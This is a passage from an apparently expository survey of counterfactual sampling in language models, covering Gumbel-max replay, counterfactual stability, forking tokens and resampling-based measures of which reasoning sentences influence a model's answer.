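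For each edited model, the researchers took the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They then replayed the noise from 500 such continuations through the edited model. Few of these sentences concern the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit to facts about either should leave nearly all of them unchanged. The MEMIT edits were the most precise, but the texts still differed by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent, and other edits changed more. Instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player in one continuation. In another, it changed a man's birthday from October 28 to October 24 and his career to politics, when he had really been an academic.

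Replay suits this test because an unedited model would return every sentence unchanged, whereas two ordinary samples differ even without an edit. If an edit changes the probabilities of unrelated texts, some runs must change under any sampler, so the finding that the edits have side effects isn't specific to Gumbel-max sampling. The 10 to 15 percent figure depends on the sampler, since another one with the same probabilities could turn the same edit into more or fewer changed words.

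The researchers also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edited model, 54.6 percent of the replays placed the museum in Rome and 45.4 percent kept it in Paris. The method may account for some of the replays that kept Paris, because noise inferred from a text containing "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely at that position. Fresh samples from the edited model would probably name Paris somewhat less often. Other details changed along with the city. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the replayed version Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

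### Counterfactual stability

The main argument for Gumbel-max sampling is a property that Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call counterfactual stability. Suppose a run produced token i, and a change moves the probabilities from p to p′. If

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

then the run would not have produced token j instead. In other words, a run switches only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the token it had. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If a run produced A and a change raises A to 0.7, the run still produces A.

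Samplers that lay tokens along an interval can violate stability when there are three or more tokens. Suppose the decoder always lists 2021, 2024 and 2023 in that order, and a change moves their probabilities from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The old segment for 2024 ran from 0.6 to 0.8, which lies within the new segment for 2023, from 0.6 to 1. Every run that wrote 2024 would have written 2023, even though the change doubled the probability of 2024. If the decoder had listed 2024 first, every run that wrote 2024 would have kept it. So the answer depends on the order in which a programmer listed the tokens, which few people would want.

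With only two tokens, stability determines the answer. The newspaper sentence makes 2021 more probable, so no run that produced 2021 can switch to 2024. The lower left cell of the table is therefore 0, so x is 0.4 and the result is again 2/3. With three or more tokens, several samplers satisfy stability but give different answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also appeal to a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. If a sampler works this way, with independent noise from a single distribution and more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts Thurstone's model, but a decoder that uses only one random number for each token it generates doesn't fit that model.

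Chatzi and colleagues tested how stability affects whole texts. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story departed from the original within a few words. With the old noise, it stayed the same for another sentence and a half, up to the sighting of the island, and then diverged to a happy ending in which Maeve's lost love returns.

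This one pair of stories doesn't show that the model gives happier endings to captains called Maeve, since with different noise, changing the name might have had no effect or the opposite effect. Many runs with each name would settle that, and those runs don't need to share noise.

In a larger test, the group replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 user questions and regenerated what followed. For both models tested, replay stayed closer to the original text than fresh sampling did. It also did so under top-p sampling, where stability is not guaranteed. This is because a token that the cut-off excluded from the original run may have had very high noise, and it can be selected if the change makes it eligible again.

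The same group had models invent census records and then changed each person's sex. With Llama 3, the invented men and women had the same median income. But under replay, most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The share of people whose income would have fallen depends on the sampler, for the same reason that x did in the table, but the average effect of changing the sex doesn't, because it is the difference between the average incomes under the two versions.

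### Whether a fresh run is already the answer

Beckers rejects the idea that these counterfactuals need special machinery. Under what he calls the simple semantics, we find out what the model would have written by running it on the changed prompt. In the newspaper example, the answer is then 0.4, whatever the model originally wrote. He argues that a sampled token is meant to be truly random, so we learn from a run only that this prefix led to this token. Any change to the prompt changes every later prefix, so we can't learn anything about the changed case from the original run.

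A critic could reply that real decoders use pseudo-random numbers, so there is a fact about what they would have done. Beckers accepts this but thinks the fact is rarely worth knowing. If the decoder takes its seed from the clock, what it would have written with the other prompt may change if we also suppose that it ran on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. He also objects that Gumbel-max sampling adds assumptions beyond stability, which nothing in the observed run seems to justify. In his example, three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and a change makes them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. If the original run produced the middle outcome, Gumbel-max sampling gives the other two probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, whereas a fresh run after the change gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

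His view has the awkward consequence, however, that even an irrelevant change to the prompt might have changed the output. Suppose a run wrote 2024, and adding a comma to its prompt would have left every probability unchanged. With the comma, the run would have written 2024 with a probability of only 0.6, but without it the probability is 1. Beckers gives a starker case with a thousand equally likely outputs, where a run would have had only one chance in a thousand of giving the same output after an irrelevant change to the input. This is defensible if the draws are truly random, and it fits Lewis's view that a chance event and its alternative share the same history. It's less plausible for a machine that would have used the same random number after the change.

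For people who want stability, Beckers offers a version that takes the fresh-run probabilities, removes the outcomes that stability forbids, and rescales the rest. This version fails a reasonable test from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), which requires that counterfactuals, averaged over all the runs that could have happened, match the results of actually making the change. With the newspaper sentence, Beckers's stable version gives 2024 a probability of 0.4 for runs that originally wrote 2024 and 0 for runs that wrote 2021. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but 40 percent of runs with the sentence write 2024. Gumbel-max sampling passes because its average is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

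The choice between 0.4 and 2/3 therefore depends on what we know about the sampler. If the operator knows the sampler and recorded its noise, the counterfactual has a definite yes-or-no answer. Without that record, 0.4 is the probability that the changed prompt produces 2024, and 2/3 depends on an assumption about how the token was drawn. Someone who wants to know whether a new prompt would have prevented a past failure should ask for the fresh-run figure and the range allowed by the bounds. Beckers adds that a method that favours the original output makes it harder to find the changes that would have altered it, which are the changes people look for when they want an explanation.

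### When the texts diverge

Replay matches noise by position, so an extra word causes the same problem as it does with a logged seed. Suppose the newspaper sentence also makes the model begin its answer with "In". The noise that favoured Charles in the original run then applies to the choice of year, where Charles is very unlikely. That noise gives no information about whether 2024 or 2021 is favoured, so the run writes 2024 with probability 0.4, as a fresh run would. The name is also a fresh draw, so adding a word with no meaning of its own lowers the probability of Charles from 0.70 to 0.44.

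One reply is that the answer is correct for a decoder that really uses noise in this order, because the decoder would have used its second set of noise values for the second token, whatever that token was about. This defends the counterfactual as a fact about the decoder, but gives no reason to read meaning into the later parts of the text.

Replay clearly shows whether and where the change first affects the text, because both texts have the same words in the same positions up to that point. After that, the old noise mostly behaves like new noise, though it makes the original words slightly more likely where they happen to fit at the same position. The rest of the text is therefore a reasonable sample of what the changed model might write, but it has little connection to the original text.

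For some uses, the counterfactual has to be useful but not necessarily true. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise from a student's essay or summary and replay it while a model rewrites the text to earn a different score, so that the example stays close to the student's own work. No sampler wrote the original, so there was no real noise to recover, and McNichols and colleagues call Gumbel-max sampling a modelling choice. They also multiply the noise by 0.1 or less, which is equivalent to replaying it at a temperature of 0.1 or less. With a fine-tuned Llama model, replay raised similarity to the students' essays from 0.22 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical, but agreement with the intended score fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Both effects were small on shorter summaries.

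### When the same token means something else

Even when positions match, replay makes the observed token more probable, even if it means something different in the new context. Pona and colleagues describe a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the changed scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Token-level replay makes option 2 more probable, although the agent originally chose the cautious option.

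Their repair, abstract counterfactuals, applies the inference to a description of the action, such as "cautious". The description works like an outcome map that takes the context into account. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed description, ignoring which token expressed it.
2. Use that noise in the new context to get probabilities for each description there.
3. Choose among the available actions according to the model's ordinary probabilities and how well each action fits the description.

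In the lion scene, this raises the probability of the options that avoid the animal. The method also needs only samples from the model, not its logits.

Pona and colleagues tested abstract counterfactuals on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, steering the model to make text about men resemble text about women. The most probable profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token-level replay and in 4 percent with abstract counterfactuals that tracked the profession. In a second test, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments. The most probable emotion in GPT2-XL's continuation changed in 32 percent of cases with token-level replay and in 2 percent with abstract counterfactuals.

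These differences are large, but the method is built to keep the profession or emotion the same, so the tests mostly confirm that it works as designed. Keeping the old value also isn't always right. If changing a word in the prompt makes an angry reply likely, a good counterfactual should often be angry.

Abstract counterfactuals also do not solve the original problem. Suppose an agent acts cautiously with probability 0.6 in one scene and 0.4 in another, and it was cautious in the first. The probability that it would have been cautious in the second can again be anything from 0 to 2/3. Describing the action in more meaningful terms improves the question, but answering it still requires an assumption about the noise.

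## Tokens at which the draw decides the outcome

Most of the random draws in a generation have little effect on the outcome, but in the British monarch example the outcome depends almost entirely on the draw that picks the year. Researchers can use ordinary resampling to find tokens whose draws matter this much, without the assumptions about noise that fixed-noise counterfactuals require.

Bigelow and colleagues study these tokens, which they call forking tokens. They consider only alternatives the model is likely to write. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a coconut" would develop differently, but a model would hardly ever write that opening, so it explains little about why the model's stories differ.

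### How far one token can move the outcome

The outcome distribution before a token is drawn is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the running example, drawing 2024 raises the probability of Charles by 0.34, and drawing 2021 lowers it by 0.51. The less likely year changes the probability more because the two shifts, weighted by the years' probabilities, must cancel out (0.6 × 0.34 = 0.4 × 0.51).

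Drawing a token with probability p therefore can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 1 − p. If the model was 99 percent certain to write a word, drawing that word changes the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point, however important the word looks to a reader. A sentence that states the decisive fact in a solution may contain no token at which the draw decides the outcome, because the model was already bound to write that sentence.

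### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues' method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from one response and resamples at every position in it:

1. The model answers the question once, usually by greedy decoding. This text is the base path. At each position, the researchers record the probabilities of the top tokens.
2. At each position, they take the ten most probable tokens and drop any with a probability below 5 percent.
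3. They add each remaining token to the base path up to that point and have the model continue 30 times.
4. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, serves as the outcome map by extracting each text's final answer.
5. The answers that follow one token give an outcome distribution for that token. Averaging these over the tokens at a position, weighted by their probabilities, gives an outcome distribution for the position.

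In the running example, the base path is 2024 and then Charles. Both years pass the 5 percent threshold. About 28 or 29 of the 30 continuations after 2024 would name Charles, compared with about 3 of the 30 after 2021. Weighting these results by the years' probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives an outcome distribution at the year's position of close to 0.61 for Charles and 0.39 against. At the next position the base path already contains 2024, so the distribution is 0.95/0.05.

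Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability under the model. This looks wrong as described, because sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent. The weighting counts the probability a second time, so a few short, likely continuations could dominate the result. A plain count of the 30 answers would avoid this.

The researchers then look for sudden changes along the base path. They reduce the distribution at each position to one number, its straight-line distance from the distribution at the start. In the example, this distance goes from 0 to 0.48 when 2024 appears in the base path, and it would go to 0.72 if 2021 appeared instead. Bayesian change-point detection fits the series of distances with straight segments that may break at any position, and estimates the probability of a break at each position. A response counts as having a change point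 if the estimated probability that it has one anywhere is at least 90 percent.

Measuring only the distance from the starting distribution can hide a fork. Suppose three answers begin equally likely, and a response moves from near certainty in the first to near certainty in the second. Both states are equally far from the start, so the switch doesn't change the distance. The detector also raised many false alarms on responses where little changed. The researchers reduced these by tuning a setting by hand and adding a little random noise to the series. The shares of responses with change points are therefore approximate.

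Change points can only show turns that the base path took. To count the turns it could have taken, Bigelow and colleagues use survival analysis, a technique that medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 away from that of the base path's token. With two possible outcomes, 0.6 corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. If hᵢ is the hazard at position i, the standard formula for surviving up to position t is

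S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

In the example, the hazard is 0.4 at the year and 0.05 at the name, so survival to the end is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Bigelow and colleagues give a different formula, 1 minus the product of the hazards, in both the preprint and the ICLR 2025 version. Under that formula, survival rises from 0.6 after the year to 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.98 after the name, but a survival probability can never rise. Their plotted curves do fall, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

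Survival is calculated as if a run returned to the base path after every harmless variation and then faced all the later hazards there. A real run that picks a different but harmless word continues from a new text, which has its own hazards. Survival is therefore not the share of ordinary runs that would give the same answer, though it is easy to misread it that way.

### What the method found in GPT-3.5

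The study dates from December 2024 and used one model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was already old. Each base path took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so the researchers analyzed only 30 questions for most of their seven tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
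| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice math problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve math problems with a free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Continue a story to one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

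The GSM8k figure is based on 30 questions and represents eight responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44 percent. The difference between CoinFlip and LastLetter is real, but the difference between GSM8k and MMLU may be due to chance.

The CoinFlip results also show that survival must be interpreted carefully. Mean survival was only 0.20, about the same as on GSM8k, even though Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the model was certain of its answer from the beginning on most CoinFlip questions. If they are right, nearly all fresh runs on those questions would give the same answer.

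A high share of change points can also have an uninteresting explanation. In many LastLetter responses, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer itself. Writing the answer settles any outcome that is still uncertain, so a fork there means only that nothing earlier had settled it. Forks in the middle of a response are more informative, and most of the forks in HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA occurred there.

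The clearest case comes from a HotpotQA question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable one during the first part of the base path. When the model began to name the actress, it wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Continuing with "Robin" instead led to a completely different set of answers. The base path later also claimed, falsely, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, but the answer was already settled by then.

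Bigelow and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of measuring the model's confidence. When they sampled 300 fresh responses to the question, Robin Tunney was the most common answer. When they had the model state its answer at the end of the base path, it gave Mia Sara a probability of almost 100 percent. Both results are correct, but they differ because the fresh responses started from the question alone, whereas the base path already contained the mistake.

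Greedy decoding can reach the less common answer, as it did here, when several less probable tokens all lead to the more common one. If "Mia" has probability 0.4 and three other openings that all lead to Robin Tunney have 0.2 each, the greedy answer is wrong even though sampled answers would be right 60 percent of the time.

The model's answer to an MMLU physics question forked late. The model wrote out a calculation that comes to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. For the first digit of the stated result, it then gave "9" a probability of 54 percent and "8" 29 percent. The base path continued with "9" and ended up with 9.8 m/s², the familiar figure for gravity on Earth.

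The strangest case is a GSM8k problem about the cost of electricity, which had two change points, both at an open parenthesis. The second came after the words "weekly consumption". If the next token was an open parenthesis, the most common final answer was $3,528, and if it was "by", the most common answer was $504. The correct answer was $21. Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the parenthesis branch may multiply by the days of the week one extra time. The word "by" leads straight into the next step of the calculation. The parenthesis only adds a unit, but it delays that step, and the model may then choose a different one.

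A fork can occur at a punctuation mark because the choice of token affects which continuations remain open. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that when the context gives a model little information, its predictions lean toward the tokens that were most frequent in its training text, which are punctuation marks, followed by articles. This may help explain why punctuation marks are among the likely candidates at forks.

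Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's probability and the chance of a change point there, which suggests that forks aren't simply places where the model sampled an improbable token. If anything, change points were slightly more common at probable tokens. Some of those must be misplaced, since a token that was almost certain can't move the outcome distribution much. The detector may have put a break a token or two away from the real one, or flagged noise in the samples as a change.

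### Replications on newer models

In the main follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with two newer eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They resampled at every token for the first model and at every sentence for the second, because its responses are much longer. They drew 200 continuations for each likely token instead of 30, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens.

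With so many samples, the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly along most of a response, with sharp jumps at a few positions. Most of the jitter seen with 20 or 30 samples was sampling error. To confirm this, the researchers split the samples into separate groups and compared the estimates. The disagreement between groups shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if chance were the only cause.

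This supports the idea of forking tokens but is evidence against the idea that the outcome shifts at every word. The original study described GPT-3.5's behaviour as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. Generation seems more accurately described as a steady process with a few real decision points. Some responses have none, and the *Forking Fast* analysis of jumps of more than 0.20 between neighbouring positions uses only 21 questions.

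The forks were also narrow. With 30 samples, the average error near forks was 0.07 when the researchers resampled at every fourth token and 0.16 at every sixteenth, a spacing that in effect missed the fork. Sampling less densely on the flat stretches would save money, but there is no way to know in advance where those are. The researchers address this with a statistical model that finds the jumps and averages neighbouring positions between them. At 30 samples and a spacing of four tokens, the model helped about as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples, but it slightly increased the error around the largest forks.

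This replication has limits. It has the same lead researcher as the original study, and it uses two small models and only multiple-choice questions. An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. In one example from the reasoning model, continuations after the fork stopped reaching any answer. The researchers cut off continuations at 1,536 tokens, so a fork like that may show only that the model had started on a longer route to an answer.

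*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) looks for better solutions by branching off from a greedy one. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy depended on where in the solution the branch began. The most common branching tokens were short pieces of notation such as "=", "+", "x" and, again, the open parenthesis. Mathematical solutions are full of such symbols, so their frequency among branching tokens doesn't show that they are more likely than other tokens to be forks.

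### Uncertain tokens that decide nothing

Resampling is expensive, and many researchers use a cheaper measure, the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. A single forward pass is enough to compute the entropy at a position, without sampling.

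Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, but not whether the choice affects the outcome. Suppose the model opens with either "Currently" or "Presently", each with probability 0.5, before it writes the year, and the probabilities in the rest of the example are the same after either word. The opening has an entropy of 1 bit, slightly more than the year's 0.97 bits. Yet the probability of Charles is 0.61 before the opening and stays 0.61 whichever word the model picks.

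The draw can also decide the outcome at a token with low entropy. After 2024, the name has an entropy of only 0.29 bits because Charles is so likely, but drawing the 5 percent option changes the answer completely.

We can measure a token's effect in the same units, by how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The entropy of the outcome is 0.96 bits before the year and averages 0.36 bits after it, so the year provides 0.61 bits of information about the outcome (the figures are rounded). The opening word provides none. If the year is 2024, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, and the name removes all of it. A token can't provide more information on average than its own entropy, so high entropy makes a large average effect possible but doesn't guarantee it.

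*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) builds this into its definition of a fork token. The paper studies diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in various orders instead of from left to right. It defines a token as a fork if the token and the meaning of the whole text each nearly determine the other. This definition excludes "Currently" and "Presently". Read strictly, it also excludes the year, because one in ten of the runs that write 2021 still answers Charles.

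Elsewhere, "fork token" often just means a token with high entropy. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that the high-entropy tokens in the output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were frequently connectives such as "since", "therefore" and "thus", while the low-entropy ones included word endings and parts of formulas. A solution can plausibly change direction at a "since", but a model may also split its probability between "therefore" and "thus" and then write the same equation after either.

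The available evidence suggests that the second kind of case is common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan a solution rather than carry it out. Most of these planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than 10 percent of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the others reflected only a choice of phrasing. The paper classified tokens by their function in the text, so this is indirect evidence about forks.

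*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks* (2026) tested how knocking out certain tokens affects a model's reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the damage had almost no correlation with entropy (less than 0.07 in either direction). But knocking out a token is different from swapping it for a likely alternative. A model may need a token that it always writes with near certainty, and the draw can't decide the outcome at such a token.

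Entropy can still be useful in practice. *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) found that 39 of 50 spikes in uncertainty coincided with mistakes. Small Llama models then tried several continuations at such points, and another model chose the best. Accuracy on financial exam questions rose by up to about 4.5 percentage points, although it fell by 2 points in one of the 24 comparisons with greedy decoding. The other model's choices may account for much of the gain, so the gain doesn't show that the draw at those spikes decided the outcome. The model might also have made the same mistake whichever likely token was drawn.

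A sensible compromise is to use entropy to pick candidate tokens and resampling to test them. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) does this for a task in which a model decides whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same thing. The method replaces the token at each candidate position with a likely alternative, generates several continuations, and classifies the token as a fork if the share that end in a different answer from the original response exceeds a threshold. In one response, a high-entropy position offered a choice between "company" and "company's", which made no real difference. In another, three positions did matter, including a choice between 2024 and 2023.

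That test can wrongly identify a fork when the original answer was a matter of luck. Suppose a run wrote "Currently", then 2021 and Elizabeth. If "Currently" is replaced with "Presently", 61 percent of the continuations will answer Charles, so a test with a threshold of one half counts the opening word as a fork. The test needs a second set of continuations that keep "Currently" for comparison. Of these, 61 percent would also answer Charles, which would show that the replacement made no difference. Forking Paths Analysis avoids the problem because it compares distributions with each other rather than with a single answer.

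### Critical, pivotal and cliff tokens

Several other terms describe tokens that affect whether a model gets a problem right. Pivotal tokens, a term from Microsoft's 2024 report on its Phi-4 model, sharply raise or lower the probability of a correct answer. Critical tokens occur in wrong solutions and do much to make them fail, so continuations from them rarely reach the right answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) adds a third term, for a token at which the success probability drops by a statistically significant amount. It notes that researchers have used different names for this probability, which they all estimate by sampling many continuations from a given point and counting correct answers.

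If Charles is the correct answer, 2021 is a cliff token, because it reduces the success probability from 0.61 to 0.10. The year is pivotal in both directions. Whether 2021 is also critical depends on how strict the cut-off is, since the model still answers Charles in one run out of ten.

All three are forking tokens under one outcome map, which sorts texts into right and wrong. This map is a natural choice for training models to solve problems, but it hides some forks between wrong answers. In the electricity problem, the choice between the parenthesis and "by" changed the most common answer from $3,528 to $504. Both are wrong, so the success probability may have been close to zero either way, and a search for pivotal tokens could have missed this position. Someone explaining why a particular run produced $3,528 would still need to know about it.

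Random error is a greater problem for a search that looks only for drops. With 30 continuations per position and a true success probability of one half, each estimate is typically off by 9 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates by about 13. A long solution will therefore contain many apparent drops of that size even if the true success probability never changes. *Cliff Tokens* uses a significance test instead of a fixed cut-off for this reason. More continuations would also help, but the computation needed grows with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more positions to test and longer continuations.

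### Forks in open-ended writing

Which tokens are forks depends on the choice of outcome map. That choice is obvious for a question with a final answer, but not for a story, a biography or a piece of advice.

Suppose a model writes stories about a boy who wakes up somewhere strange. It names him Joe or Sam with equal probability, then has him wake up in a hotel with probability 0.6 or a spaceship with probability 0.4. Whatever his name, the hotel leads to holiday stories and the spaceship to science fiction, and 70 percent of the stories in each setting end happily. Only the place is a fork if we sort the stories by genre, and only the name is if we sort them by the hero's name. Neither is a fork if we sort them by whether they end happily.

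A map from texts to outcomes is useless if it counts every different text as a different outcome, because then every choice of token is a fork, even the choice between "Currently" and "Presently". It is also useless if it counts all stories as the same outcome, because then there are no forks. Between these extremes, merging outcomes can hide a fork but can't create one, as long as we measure the difference between two distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability.

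The straight-line distance used in the original *Forking Paths* study doesn't have this property. Suppose one token leads to ten equally likely plots and another leads to ten entirely different ones, also equally likely. The total variation is 1, its maximum, but the straight-line distance is only about 0.45. That is below the survival analysis's threshold of 0.6, so the token wouldn't count as a hazard. If we merge each group of ten plots into one genre, the straight-line distance rises to 1.41. Total variation is the better choice for tasks with many possible outcomes, and *Forking Fast* uses it.

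Bigelow and colleagues did include stories, but they avoided the difficulty by telling the model to finish with one of two given endings. They found a change point in 7 percent of the responses, or about two stories out of 30. This figure therefore measures how often a sudden turn decided between those endings, not how often the characters, setting or tone depended on a single token.

For truly open-ended text, they suggest replacing the final answer with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and averaging the embeddings over the continuations. But averaging can hide a fork. If one token leads to very cheerful stories half the time and very bleak ones the other half, and another token always leads to stories in between, the two averages may be nearly the same.

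Semantic clustering keeps the outcomes separate by grouping texts that mean the same thing and treating each group as one outcome. For example, a strict rule puts two answers together only if each implies the other. This works well for short factual answers, where "Charles" and "King Charles III" belong together, but less well for stories. Two stories hardly ever imply each other, so the rule would put almost every story in its own group. A looser rule requires deciding which differences to ignore.

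Other studies of story generation judge whether two stories are alike in different ways. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) scores the similarity of pairs of stories with either BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, or a measure of sentence meaning. With BLEU, a retelling in new words looks like a new story. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares where the turning points of the plot fall and how the emotions develop. By that standard, a holiday story and a space adventure are alike in structure if their turning points fall in the same places.

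People who work with language models don't agree on a standard either. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use the models for open-ended tasks. All wanted to know about the range of possible outputs, but they didn't share a definition of it and usually judged it by reading five to ten samples. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet, and got many different plots in which the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido. She wasn't sure whether to call those stories similar.

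Reif and colleagues then built a tool called GROVE, which displays many outputs to the same prompt as paths through a single graph. The paths merge where outputs share words and split where they differ. When they asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, the graph made it obvious that most of the figures were called Elara and that most of the texts followed the same sentence pattern, which no one could tell from a single biography.

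In three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 participants, Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of the outputs. Participants were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more diverse, and they strongly preferred it for this task. They were more accurate with the list when finding specific differences between two sets and when understanding a single set. Most participants wanted to have both the graph and the list.

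A split in such a graph shows only that the wording differs after a certain point, so it may not be a forking token. A choice between synonyms such as "Currently" and "Presently" also produces a split. And because paths can merge again, outputs that pass through the same word may have reached it from different prefixes. The share of outputs that follows each branch from that word is then a mixture over those prefixes, and may not match the model's probabilities for any one of them. Testing whether a split is a fork still requires picking a prefix, continuing from it many times with each of the likely tokens, and comparing the outcomes.

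The outcome map for that comparison should depend on why someone is asking. A novelist who wants to know why a draft turned bleak should sort continuations by mood, while a safety team should sort them by whether they contain harmful advice. It is best to choose the map before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough ways of sorting the texts can make almost any uncertain token look decisive.

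## Measuring the influence of a reasoning step by resampling

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a reader usually wants to know which steps led to the answer. Finding forking tokens only partly helps, because a model can word the same step in many ways. A decision to convert a number to decimal might begin with "Alternatively", "Let me" or "Maybe", and none of these words determines whether the conversion happens. Researchers have therefore used resampling to measure the influence of whole sentences.

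### Why one chain of thought is not enough

In *Thought Branches*, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Macar and colleagues call a single chain of thought "fundamentally inadequate" for interpreting a reasoning model. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A claim that a sentence caused an answer implies something about what the model would have done without the sentence.
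2. The model reaches its answer through many random draws, so at any point in the text there is a distribution of possible continuations.
3. A single chain of thought contains one continuation with the sentence and none without it.
4. Resampling with and without the sentence gives an estimate of both distributions.

This is convincing for causal claims. In the monarch example, the transcript of a run that wrote 2021 and then Elizabeth doesn't show what would have followed 2024. Collecting more transcripts without changing anything doesn't solve the problem. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen résumés, the decision was no in 99 percent of the runs containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", but writing the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

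The argument also applies more widely than the paper claims. The paper contrasts reasoning models with other language models, whose computation it describes as a deterministic path through a single forward pass. That description is true of computing one set of next-token probabilities, but any model that samples several tokens conditions later tokens on the ones it has already sampled. The model in the monarch example writes no chain of thought, yet we still have to compare continuations to find out how the year affected the output.

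Resampling does not completely remove the dependence on a single text. It starts from sentences that appeared in a particular run and measures their effects given the text before them. The same sentence may have a different effect in another chain of thought.

### Sentences as the unit of reasoning

Much of the method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. It argued that a sentence is about the right size of unit, because a token is rarely a complete step and a paragraph often contains several. Sentences also often match the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide up a chain of thought.

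The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The model attempted 1,000 competition-style math problems ten times each, and ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time were selected. Resampling needs problems like these because if every run gives the same answer, there is no variation for a sentence to explain. One correct and one incorrect response were taken for each problem. These 20 responses averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence comes to nearly 290,000 continuations. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing uncertainty.

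### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

An older way to measure a step's influence is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence and measured how much the distribution of answers changed from one sentence to the next. Calculations had the largest effect. But this method can be misleading when an earlier plan made a calculation almost inevitable, because it attributes the plan's effect to the calculation that carries it out.

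Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in that place and then everything after it.
3. From this second set, discard the rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
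4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P is the distribution of answers after a replacement with a different meaning, and Q is the distribution after the original sentence. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. Bogdan and colleagues call the result counterfactual importance, or resampling importance if it is computed without step 3.

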